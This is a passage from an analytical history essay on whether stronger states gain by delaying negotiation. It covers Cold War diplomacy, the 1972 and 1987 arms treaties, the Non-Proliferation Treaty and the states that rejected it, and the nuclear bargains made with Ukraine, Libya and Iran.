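Coral Bell, an Australian scholar of international relations, followed this policy through the 1950s in her book *Negotiation from Strength* (1962). She argued that the time for talks kept moving further off. *Power and International Relations* (2014), Ball and Lee's volume of essays on Bell, summarises her case. Western leaders were so intent on building up absolute military strength that they lost sight of their relative strength, which was high in the early to mid-1950s. They worried about the risks of negotiating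 and overlooked the harm in putting it off indefinitely. By the early 1960s, Soviet diplomacy had narrowed the agenda to whether the West could keep its special status in West Berlin.

A state's absolute strength can grow while its relative strength falls, which may weaken its negotiating position. For example, suppose the terms a state can get depend on its share of the two sides' combined strength. If the leader has 60 units and the rival has 20, the leader's share is 75 percent. If each then adds 30 units, the leader is 50 percent stronger, but its share falls to 90 out of 140, or about 64 percent. To get better terms by waiting, the leader would have to add more than three units for every one the rival adds.

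Kirkus Reviews' short review of Bell's *Negotiation from Strength* quotes her verdict that by 1960 the policy had left the West in a negotiating position "much inferior" to that of 1950. It also notes that she offered little alternative. Bell had no access to official documents and couldn't know what Moscow would have accepted, so her argument is strongest as an account of how Western governments behaved. Whether they lost anything by it depends on what the Soviets were really offering.

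### Three openings

Winston Churchill had wanted to settle with the Soviets before they had the bomb. In October 1948, as leader of the opposition, he told a Conservative conference at Llandudno that the Western nations should "formulate their just demands while they have the atomic power". His demands included Soviet withdrawal from the capitals of Eastern Europe. In April of that year he had privately told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to destroy Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany.

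Churchill was right that the American nuclear monopoly would lose its value over time, but his proposal was closer to an ultimatum than an offer. Stalin was already blockading Berlin despite the American bombs. It is hard to believe that he would have given up half of Europe on demand, so the United States probably passed up little more than a gamble by not making the demand in 1948.

The Stalin Note of 10 March 1952 was a more definite opening for negotiation. In it, the Soviet government proposed that the United States, Britain and France join it in a peace treaty with a united Germany. All occupation forces would leave within a year of the treaty taking effect, and Germany could have its own armed forces for defence. In return, Germany would accept its postwar borders and stay out of any alliance directed against a country that had fought it in the war. The note did not mention free elections.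 It arrived while the Western governments were preparing to bring West German troops into a planned European army, the European Defence Community.

The three governments replied that free elections under United Nations supervision had to come first and that the new German government should be able to choose its own alliances. Moscow agreed in April to discuss elections, but wanted the four occupying powers to supervise them. The two sides exchanged notes until September but never held a conference. Meanwhile, in May, the Western governments signed the treaties with West Germany.

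They had reasons to be wary. American officials had already concluded, in the 1951 briefing in Love's file, that a neutral West Germany would make it almost impossible to defend the rest of Europe west of the Rhine. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, dreaded that the four powers would make a deal without him. Long talks about unity would also clearly delay German rearmament, which was probably much of their purpose.

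Historians have argued about the note ever since. Rolf Steininger, working from Western archives in the 1980s, thought the West had missed a real chance by refusing to test the offer, and Wilfried Loth believes that Stalin did want a united, neutral Germany. But Soviet documents that Peter Ruggenthaler published in *Stalins großer Bluff* (2007) support the view most specialists now hold, that Moscow expected a refusal, intended to blame the West for dividing Germany, and meant to go on building up its East German state. On 7 April, before sending his second note, Stalin told the East German leaders that the West would reject any proposal and that they should organise their own state.

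This doesn't quite prove that he would have backed out if the West had said yes. A conference would have helped settle the question, though it would have delayed the European army somewhat. The French parliament rejected that army in August 1954 anyway.

After Stalin died on 5 March 1953, his successors said they could settle every dispute peacefully. Eisenhower, the new American president, answered in April that he wanted deeds first, such as a treaty for Austria and an armistice in Korea. Churchill, who was prime minister again, called in May for a summit meeting. He had become deeply troubled by the prospect of nuclear war, according to the Churchill Archive, and he spent much of his last term trying to arrange a summit. Eisenhower, Adenauer and many of Churchill's own officials resisted. Churchill had a stroke in June, the same month that Soviet troops crushed an uprising in East Germany.

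Acheson, now out of office, called the new Soviet policy the "greatest accolade of our united success" in *The High Price of World Leadership*, and also an attempt to split the Western coalition. He may have been right on both counts. But on this reasoning it is never time to talk, because if the Soviets are rigid, the West isn't yet strong enough, and if they soften, the policy is working and the West should beware of a trick.

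Historians are less sure about 1953 than about 1952. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, may have been willing to trade East Germany for a neutral united one, although much of the evidence comes from the colleagues who had him arrested that June. Melvyn Leffler's *For the Soul of Mankind* (2007) describes leaders on both sides who wanted to lower tension but were too afraid of what a united Germany might do. The West probably lost a chance at smaller agreements. The Soviets backed the talks that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953, and in May 1955 they agreed to leave Austria in exchange for its neutrality. Supporters of building strength can point out that West Germany had joined NATO days earlier. Yet the Austrian settlement created a neutral state between the blocs, which Nitze's group had thought unrealistic for any important country.

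### Why the stronger side waits

Most of the reasons for waiting made sense in any given year. But each year's build-up promised better terms the next, so there was always a case for waiting another year. After the plan for a European army collapsed, Time's *The New Face* quoted Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, telling the House of Commons that stability and a common purpose in the West would provide the "essential basis" for an understanding with the East. This was four years after Acheson's speeches, and the West was still trying to establish the conditions for such an understanding.

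An early offer was also politically dangerous at home. Richard Nixon called Acheson the "Red Dean" and accused him of "a form of pink eye" towards communism, even though Acheson was refusing to seek talks with Moscow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Dean Acheson and the Birth of the Liberal International Order*. Congress would have treated Acheson far worse if he had offered to give up the alliance with West Germany in exchange for German reunification.

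Negotiation also worried America's allies. Adenauer could reasonably suspect that any American deal with Moscow would sacrifice West German interests, and Washington needed West German soldiers. According to Ball and Lee, Bell concluded that an alliance may end up bound to the aims of its most vulnerable members. Those members tend to see any proposal as a bad bargain because they have the most to lose from one.

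Nobody had agreed on how much strength was enough. In February 1952 NATO ministers set a goal of 96 divisions by 1954, but they soon gave it up. No government had promised to make the Soviets an offer once they met it. According to Time's *The Tired Line*, John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, would sign a disarmament agreement only if it could be inspected and enforced and didn't tilt the balance towards Moscow. Someone could argue that nearly any concession failed the second condition.

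Bell noticed a further difficulty, which I think is the most serious of all for the policy.

She observed that states will risk more to avoid a loss than to make a gain. Moscow would therefore run greater risks to keep Eastern Europe than Washington would to free it. Western strength could protect West Berlin, but it was poorly suited to winning the concessions on Acheson's Berkeley list. When Soviet troops crushed the Hungarian revolution in 1956, the United States stayed out. The West probably could not have built enough strength in the 1950s to get the terms it was waiting for.

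By Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen's count, the American stockpile grew from about 300 warheads in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the Soviet one from about five to about 1,600. America was still far ahead, but the Soviet Union, which could barely have reached American cities in 1950, could have destroyed some of them by 1960. Much of the later American build-up added little to America's bargaining power, while the first few hundred Soviet weapons greatly weakened it.

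By December 1957, two months after the Soviets launched the first satellite, The Spectator's *Skirting the Summit* (1957) described West European opinion as moving towards talks "before it is too late". Acheson hadn't changed his position. In October he was still calling for more conventional troops in Europe, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Acheson Calls for Troop Strength* (1957). When George Kennan, who had first proposed the policy of containing the Soviet Union, called for both sides to pull their forces back, Acheson bought space in German newspapers to denounce him, according to The Spectator's *Against Kennan* (1958). In November 1958 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin, so the next big negotiation was about a position the West already held, on a timetable set by the Soviets.

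### The agreements of 1972

The first treaties to limit strategic arms came only after the United States had lost most of its lead. In May 1972 Richard Nixon, now president, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. It left the Soviet Union with more launchers, but it didn't limit bombers or missiles with several warheads, and the United States kept its advantages in both.

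The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, attributes the delay to Soviet reluctance to discuss limits before catching up. A state that is behind has good reason to refuse a freeze, because it would stay behind. The timing fits this explanation, since Lyndon Johnson's government proposed limits in 1967, but Moscow agreed to talks only in 1968, when its missile force was growing fast. The talks began in November 1969.

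Parity was only part of the explanation. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger had just opened relations with China, which worried Moscow, and they could offer the Soviets easier trade. Bell admired Kissinger's diplomacy. James Richardson, a contributor to Ball and Lee, thinks Kissinger corrected the fault she had found in the 1950s, because he judged America's overall strength against that of its communist rivals and used it to bargain. American missile defence technology also helped, as the Soviets wanted to limit such defences partly because they feared it. The United States did therefore bargain from a lead, but only in one kind of weapon, and each country could still destroy the other.

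The agreements also fit Acheson's rule that treaties should register existing facts, but the fact they registered was rough equality, which he had hoped to avoid. They reduced very little, and both sides went on adding warheads.

Ferguson draws a different lesson for AI, arguing that China needs arms control now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. He urges Washington to seek a détente. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in the late 1940s, and Stalin preferred to catch up. Ferguson answers that Truman was obviously restrained and that today's American leaders are much less so. That would give Beijing more reason to want limits, but also more reason to distrust them. Ferguson himself thinks China might move against Taiwan instead.

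### The INF Treaty

The best example of negotiating from strength is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach any city in Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided both to station 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983 and to offer talks on limiting such weapons. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side should have any. The Soviet Union refused, and its negotiators walked out when the American missiles began arriving in November 1983.

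The Soviets returned to the talks in March 1985, as Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The treaty that he and Reagan signed banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which was essentially the proposal Moscow had rejected six years earlier. The Soviets destroyed 1,846 missiles and the Americans 846. Inspectors from each side watched the other, and the Soviets had never before accepted such intrusive inspection. Without the American missiles in Europe, Reagan would have had little to trade for the SS-20s.

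NATO had also avoided some of the problems of the 1950s. It made its offer before deploying anything, and it named the weapons it would give up and what it wanted in return, so nobody had to decide in the abstract when the West was strong enough to negotiate. Reagan did declare in January 1984 that America was in its strongest position in years to work with the Soviets, and few Americans could accuse him of being soft on communism. Bell later praised his handling of Moscow.

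Western strength doesn't explain why the deal came when it did. The missiles were in place from late 1983, and for more than a year they led to fear of war but no talks. Gorbachev made the difference. He wanted to cut military spending, and in February 1987 he dropped his demand that any deal on these missiles also restrict Reagan's planned missile defences. In December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops and asked for nothing in return, which suggests that he would have reduced his forces somewhat whatever NATO did. Western strength may have helped convince Soviet leaders that the competition was hopeless, as Reagan's admirers argue, but the same pressure had made Gorbachev's predecessors more hostile.

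By 1987, the United States no longer had anything like its nuclear lead of 1950, and both countries had more than 20,000 warheads. Gorbachev could scrap a whole class of missiles without trusting Reagan's successors with his country's survival, because he had thousands of other nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Stalin had none when Baruch made his offer in 1946.

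## The nuclear nonproliferation bargain and the states that refused it

After the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for an international atomic authority, the United States made a smaller offer. In the 1950s it shared reactors, fuel and training with other countries. In the 1960s it drafted a treaty with the Soviet Union under which countries without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them. In return, they would get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the countries that already had the bomb would promise to negotiate on disarmament.

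All but a few states have since joined the treaty, so it is the largest trial so far of offering benefits in exchange for restraint. But France, China and India rejected the bargain when it mattered most, and several countries that accepted it did so for reasons that had little to do with the benefits.

### From Atoms for Peace to the treaty

President Dwight Eisenhower made the first offer at the United Nations on 8 December 1953. In *Atoms for Peace* (Eisenhower Library, 1953), he warned that other countries, "possibly all others", would eventually gain the nuclear knowledge that a few then had, and that even a vast superiority in bombs would not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack.

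Eisenhower proposed that the atomic powers give some of their uranium and fissionable material to a new International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would store it safely and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and electricity for "power-starved areas". The first contributions would be small, which he thought an advantage because governments could begin without first agreeing on a worldwide system of inspection. Such an agreement had been impossible in 1946.

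The plan was generous, but it also suited the United States, which had the larger stockpile. Eisenhower wrote in his diary two days later that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position. The common pool of material stayed small. The agency started work in 1957, but most of the help went directly from one government to another. Recipients generally had to promise to use the supplied items peacefully, but they didn't have to promise never to build a bomb by other means.

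The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1 July 1968 added that second promise. The main terms, as they stand in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, are these:

- Article I: the nuclear-weapon states will not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and will not help other states to make them.
- Article II: the other states will not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons.
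- Article III: the other states will accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities by the International Atomic Energy Agency. No member may export nuclear material or specialised equipment to them without it.
- Article IV: all members keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others will cooperate in doing so.
- Article VI: all members will negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on disarmament.

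A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. This definition covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, and no other state can qualify.

The treaty defines the duties of non-nuclear members much more precisely than those of the nuclear powers. A new non-nuclear member has to begin negotiating its inspection agreement at once and bring it into force within eighteen months. The nuclear powers have no deadline for disarming, and the treaty doesn't require them to accept inspections. They only have to negotiate, so it is hard to show that they have broken their promise. Any member can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though that right may be of little use to a country that has dismantled its facilities.

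The non-nuclear states did improve the terms slightly. The record of the UN General Assembly's First Committee for 29 May 1968 describes nearly five weeks of debate involving more than seventy delegations. The sponsors then strengthened Article IV to mention equipment and materials as well as information. On 12 June the Assembly approved the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including those of France and India.

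### Why the two superpowers wrote it together

The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but neither gained from a world with more nuclear powers. Moscow particularly wanted to keep the bomb away from West Germany. In the early 1960s Washington was promoting a "multilateral force", which Time's *The Razor's Edge* describes as 25 surface ships carrying Polaris missiles, with mixed crews from NATO countries. The Americans would keep ultimate control of the weapons. They hoped the force would satisfy the Germans without giving them a bomb of their own, but the Soviets and the French saw it as a first step towards a German bomb.

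By late 1966 the United States had given up its plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet. The Soviet Union accepted that American weapons could stay in Europe under American control and that NATO allies could consult about their use. Article I of the treaty records the compromise by banning any transfer of nuclear weapons "directly, or indirectly". In August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament committee in Geneva. Much of the bargaining was therefore between the two leading nuclear powers, about what each could do with its allies, and the states that had to give up the option of building nuclear weapons saw a nearly finished text.

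Stanley Hoffmann's *De Gaulle, Europe, Atlantic Alliance* (1964) described how American thinking about arms control could look from Paris like an invitation to the Russians to run a duopoly, in which both superpowers would stop other states from rising to their rank.

China made a stronger accusation. In August 1963 Peking Radio claimed that Washington and Moscow were colluding to stop China from getting the bomb, and the State Department dismissed this as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. The charge was partly true. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson showed from declassified files in 2000 that President John Kennedy had told his envoy in Moscow in July 1963 to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

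### France

In December 1962, at a meeting in the Bahamas, Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles and offered France similar terms, under which both countries would put their forces into a multilateral force. President Charles de Gaulle refused at a press conference on 14 January 1963. The radio reporter Courrière (1963) recorded the press conference in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*.

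De Gaulle's main argument was that no one, "and in particular no one in America", could say whether, when or how far the United States would use its nuclear weapons to defend Europe. America had been able to protect Europe at little risk to itself while it alone had the bomb, or while Soviet bombs could not reach it, but the Soviets could now destroy American cities. He granted that American nuclear weapons were still the essential guarantee of world peace, and he praised Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, but he said that alliances "have no absolute virtue". His practical objection was that France had neither submarines to launch Polaris missiles nor warheads to put on them, and by the time it had both it would probably have missiles of its own.

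France also refused to join the 1963 test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow talks shows that Khrushchev and the American negotiator agreed it was important for France to join later. Time's *Ring-Around-the-Rockets* quotes de Gaulle, who announced the refusal, as saying that if France gave up its small force, "her own security and her own independence would never more belong to her".

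Security and independence are hard to separate in that sentence, and probably were for him too. Goodman (1967) traces de Gaulle's quarrel with NATO to France's rank in the alliance, which was level with the other continental countries, while Britain had a special nuclear relationship with America. He vowed that France would have at least Britain's status. Pierre Messmer, his defence minister, instead emphasised military control, explaining in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that for de Gaulle a country was independent only if it controlled its own armed forces, since otherwise others might drag it into a war.

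The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), distinguishes three explanations: security threats, domestic politics, and norms, which include ideas about what a great power ought to have. He considers France a strong case for norms. West Germany and Italy had as much reason as France to doubt American protection, and neither built a bomb. Domestic politics also played a part in France. Officials in the French atomic energy agency spent much of the 1950s preparing for a weapon under weak governments, and a prime minister ordered preparations for the first test before de Gaulle returned to power in 1958. De Gaulle had therefore inherited the programme he explained in his 1963 speech.

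### China

China argued publicly that the nuclear powers were protecting a monopoly. On 31 July 1963 it denounced the test ban as a fraud and proposed instead that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons. Premier Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to other governments in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed. As first steps, countries would end all tests, close every military base on foreign soil and set up nuclear-free zones, including one for Asia and the Pacific that contained the United States. The United States was never going to accept this, because it would have had to leave Japan, South Korea and Taiwan before China gave up anything.

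The Chinese ambassador in Warsaw, Wang, was more revealing in private. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) describes his three-hour meeting with his American counterpart on 7 August. Some of his complaints were about status. He said that no major international question could be settled without China, and he resented a speech in which Kennedy had divided countries into stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible. He also listed the American forces around China's coast: the fortifications on Guam, nuclear-armed units in Korea and Taiwan, and the carriers and submarines in the Pacific. This part of the complaint was more than propaganda, because China had started its weapons programme in 1955, during a crisis over Taiwan in which American leaders had talked openly of using atomic bombs.

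China had also learned not to rely on its ally. The Soviet Union promised in 1957 to help China build a bomb, then withdrew the help in June 1959. According to Time's *The Nonsigners*, China accused Khrushchev of breaking the promise as "a gift" to Eisenhower before their talks at Camp David. Moscow answered in August 1963 that China wasn't ready to produce nuclear arms in quantity and that two or three bombs would not solve its problem, as NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* reported. That answer gave China a good reason to develop the bomb on its own.

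China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) said the aim was to break the nuclear monopoly, and complained of the nuclear powers: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty". China also promised never to use nuclear weapons first. But in June 1966, when the American ambassador asked about a mutual no-first-use promise in connection with the test ban, the *People's Daily* called the idea a fraud to lure China into the treaty, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*.

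China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, and France followed in August. Both had large arsenals by then, and because both had tested before 1967, they entered as nuclear-weapon states. They kept their weapons and gave up the right to help other states get them. China now supports the system it had attacked, and its foreign ministry's *Statement by Director-General of the Department of Arms* calls for balanced progress on the treaty's three pillars of disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful use. This suggests that China had objected to the nuclear monopoly largely because it was excluded from it.

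### India

India had no bomb in 1968, so it would have given up far more by joining the treaty. In a United Nations debate in 1966, one speaker listed India and Canada among the countries that had renounced nuclear weapons for all time. Delegates also asked what guarantees such countries could expect, according to the UN General Assembly record.

India objected that the treaty was discriminatory. P. N. Haksar, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's closest adviser, explained the objection to her in a top-secret note of 20 April 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968). He wrote that the treaty did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from enlarging their arsenals, and that it put inspectors in everyone else's plants while exempting those of the nuclear powers. He added that it reflected a "coincidence of interest" between Washington and Moscow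 that might not last. Haksar said that nuclear weapons were neither necessary nor desirable for India, and that refusing to sign would be a protest, "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open".

Since he was writing in secret, he evidently did not make the argument about discrimination only for public effect. But the note also describes China, which had the bomb and would not be signing the treaty, as a neighbour with "obviously hostile" intentions. India had lost a border war to China in 1962. Haksar told the delegation at the United Nations to neither overplay nor underplay the Chinese threat and not to mention Pakistan at all, so the public case understated the security motive. The delegates could vote for improvements to the treaty, but they were then to explain that the improvements did not go far enough, and Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that they would not.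 *Non-Proliferation Treaty and Brief Answers*, by the diplomat Husain (1968), records another set of instructions, which adds that India should not press its complaint about inspections so hard that it embarrassed the Soviet Union.

*NPT@50*, a study of these files by the Indian research institute IDSA, concludes that India had decided to refuse before the final joint draft appeared in March 1968. A better offer might not have changed that decision. In 1967, the Indian delegate in Geneva, V. C. Trivedi, had told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, "Nobody wants any compensation". He wanted every country, including the nuclear powers, to stop making fissile material for weapons.

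A security guarantee might have tempted India more than reactors did. In 1967 Indira Gandhi's government sent an envoy to the main capitals to ask about guarantees against a Chinese nuclear attack, and he returned without a firm commitment. The nuclear powers offered a promise through the Security Council in 1968, but only to states that joined the treaty. India wanted assurances for all non-nuclear states, whether or not they signed.

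On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful test. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. Sagan thinks domestic politics best explains the test. A small group of scientists had pushed for it, Indira Gandhi was facing strikes and falling popularity, and she consulted few defence officials. India didn't test again for 24 years, which is hard to reconcile with a pressing military need.

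In May 1998, two months after the Hindu nationalist BJP won power, India carried out five more tests and declared itself a nuclear power. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the new prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). He wrote that the rise of China and continued strains with Pakistan had greatly troubled India in the 1980s and 1990s, while the nuclear powers showed no sign of disarming. In 1995 the treaty's members had extended it indefinitely, which made its division of the world permanent. The essay's abstract summarizes Singh's challenge as "If nuclear deterrence works in the West, why won't it work in India?" The countries that rely on deterrence have never answered this fair question very well.

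The security argument did not persuade Indian critics. Himal's *India Doomsday Clock* argued that relations with China had improved and that India was militarily safer before the tests than it had been ten years earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* accepts that Indian leaders had come to agree that the bomb was essential to security, but also cites "a widespread public thirst for international recognition". It says another government might well have tested sooner or later, but the BJP acted so quickly that the election seems to have decided the date. Pakistan tested two and a half weeks later, which left India no safer.

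The United States responded to India's nuclear tests with sanctions and talks. Brookings' *Engaging India* (2016), the American negotiator's account, attributes the tests to a long-standing dispute over international rules. India won most of that dispute. In 2005 Washington offered it civilian nuclear cooperation, and in 2008 the main nuclear exporters exempted it from their rule against nuclear trade with states outside the treaty. After refusing the bargain for forty years, India gained the civilian trade that other countries had received for joining. It opened some of its reactors to inspection but kept its weapons.

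### Why American allies accepted

West Germany and Japan could both have built nuclear weapons, and neither liked the treaty. Franz Josef Strauss, the German finance minister, called it a new Versailles of cosmic proportions. Unlike India, both countries had an American alliance backed by nuclear weapons and by troops on their soil. President Lyndon Johnson told the Japanese prime minister in 1965 that Japan could depend on American protection. NATO set up a planning group in which German ministers could discuss how the alliance would use its nuclear weapons. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975, and Japan signed in 1970 and ratified in 1976.

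The American guarantee worked partly as a threat. Gene Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015) argues that Washington made protection of West Germany conditional on its staying non-nuclear, and that Bonn gave way because it couldn't face the Red Army alone. France had the same American promise but depended less on American soldiers, and its neighbours would tolerate more from it than from a recently defeated Germany. De Gaulle could therefore doubt the guarantee in public, which no West German chancellor could realistically do.

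The United States put much more direct pressure on South Korea. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after Richard Nixon withdrew one of the two American divisions in the country. American officials discovered the programme in 1974. They persuaded France to cancel the sale of a plant that could have separated plutonium and warned Park that he was risking the whole alliance, including loans and reactor sales. He dropped the French plant in January 1976. South Korea had ratified the treaty in 1975, but that alone didn't stop the programme.

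Taiwan started nuclear weapons research after the Chinese test of 1964. The United States forced it to dismantle a plutonium laboratory in the late 1970s. By then Taiwan was a member of the treaty and had accepted inspections. Taiwan resumed the work anyway, until a senior Taiwanese scientist who had been informing the CIA fled to America in January 1988. Washington then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor.

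These threats were credible in both ways that coercion requires, because the United States could plainly hurt South Korea and Taiwan by withdrawing help, and both could expect American support to continue if they gave in. A rival doesn't receive American protection, so Washington can't threaten to take it away. American success with allies is therefore weak evidence of how a rival would respond to a similar bargain.

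### Whether civilian aid bought restraint

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested the central idea of Atoms for Peace in *Spreading Temptation* (2009). He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000, then compared countries year by year to see whether those with more agreements were more likely to begin a weapons programme or acquire the bomb. His statistical models controlled for other influences, including a country's wealth, industrial capacity, conflicts with other states and membership of the treaty.

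Countries that received more aid were more likely to do both, especially if they also faced military threats. About four fifths of the countries that began weapons programmes had already received civilian help, and none began one without it between 1955 and 2000. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor seemed to raise the risk. Fuhrmann argues that aid makes a later weapons programme cheaper and gives leaders confidence that it will work. Most recipients never try to build a weapon, but those with trained staff and working reactors are more tempted if a dangerous neighbour appears. India's use of the Canadian reactor fits this account closely.

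The figures are less damning than they look, because civilian aid was so common. If 90 percent of the countries able to start a weapons programme had received aid, about 90 percent of new programmes would begin in those countries even if the aid had no effect. Fuhrmann's year-by-year comparison is better evidence than the raw proportion, but the ambition may cause the aid, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help first. Christoph Bluth and others raised this objection in *International Security* in 2010. Matthew Kroenig, a critic in the same exchange, thinks, based on his own research, that the dangerous aid is help with making weapons material or designing bombs, rather than reactors and training in general.

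Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. It argues that a nuclear power industry gives a country more skill, but also attracts more foreign scrutiny and leaves the country with more to lose if suppliers cut it off. This can be partly reconciled with Fuhrmann's result, because Fuhrmann counts agreements of all kinds and Miller looks at programmes to generate power. A research reactor can provide plutonium without making the electricity supply depend on foreigners. If Miller is right, sharing nuclear technology restrains the recipient only where it creates continuing dependence.

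Research is more favorable to the treaty than to the aid. Countries with no interest in the bomb are the most likely to sign, so Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), estimated how likely each country was to join and adjusted for this. Members were still less likely to pursue weapons. This doesn't contradict Fuhrmann's earlier finding about aid, because the promise and the inspections may restrain a country while the technology makes it more capable of building a weapon.

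Other studies put more weight on security guarantees and the threat of sanctions. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber (2014) found that countries with security guarantees from nuclear powers were less likely to seek their own weapons. In another 2014 paper, Miller argued that American sanctions work mostly by deterring countries from starting weapons programs. Since the late 1970s, countries that depend on the United States have expected sanctions and so have not started programs, while the countries that did start them were the least vulnerable to sanctions. In 1963, Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, but according to the research, the reactors explain only a small part of why there are so few, and perhaps none of it.

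### Ukraine, Libya and Iran

A state without a weapons programme gives up fairly little by joining the treaty. Three countries gave up more, and each was later attacked by at least one of the states it had dealt with.

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian soil. Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, and received fuel for its power stations, debt relief and American aid. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December that year, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. The three countries promised to go to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American diplomats chose the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees" to avoid implying an obligation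 to fight for Ukraine.

The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. The United States and Britain sent weapons and money but no troops, and the Budapest Memorandum did not require them to send any. Ukraine had received the reactor fuel promptly, but it needed Russia to keep the promise about its borders for as long as Russia was stronger.

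It is less clear that Ukraine should have kept the warheads. Mariana Budjeryn's history *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) shows that Ukraine would have needed to gain control of them and build facilities to maintain them while its economy was collapsing and both Washington and Moscow were opposed. An attempt might have brought on a crisis with Russia in the 1990s. Ukraine may have got about the best terms available, but they did not protect it from invasion, which gives other states little reason to trust a similar offer.

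Libya had less to surrender because it was still years away from a weapon, although Muammar Gaddafi had bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a Pakistani smuggling network. In December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, he announced that he would give up the programme, and American aircraft soon carried the equipment to Tennessee. The United States lifted most sanctions in 2004. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock's study *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005) concludes that the deal depended on reassuring Gaddafi that the Americans wanted him to change his policies rather than lose power.

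In March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi was crushing an uprising, and NATO countries began bombing his forces under a United Nations resolution to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. When he agreed to give up his nuclear weapons program in 2003, no one had promised to tolerate whatever he did to his own population, and he would probably not have had a working bomb by 2011 anyway. North Korea ignored both points. Within days of the first air strikes, its foreign ministry said the deal had been a way of disarming Libya before invading it.

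Iran's agreement of July 2015 was much more detailed. Iran cut its stock of low-enriched uranium from roughly 10,000 kilograms to 300, removed about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and accepted close inspection. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. In return, the United States, the European Union and the United Nations lifted sanctions. Some limits would end after 10 or 15 years, and American critics objected that Iran would by then be richer and free to expand its nuclear program. They too saw a commitment problem, but on Iran's side.

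The United States broke the agreement with Iran first. President Barack Obama had not submitted it as a treaty to the Senate, where it would have failed. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew and restored the sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran waited a year before exceeding them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which needed little further enrichment to reach weapons grade.

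Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again, and American bombers hit three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Britain, France and Germany started the process that brought back United Nations sanctions in September. The strikes heavily damaged the enrichment plants, but inspectors could no longer verify the location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile, whose size they had known almost to the kilogram.

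## Victorious powers that bound themselves

Ukraine, Libya and Iran each made a bargain with stronger states that had little to lose by later breaking it. In *After Victory* (2001), the American political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues that a strong state can build institutions that give it more to lose by breaking its own promises, and that it will often benefit from doing so.

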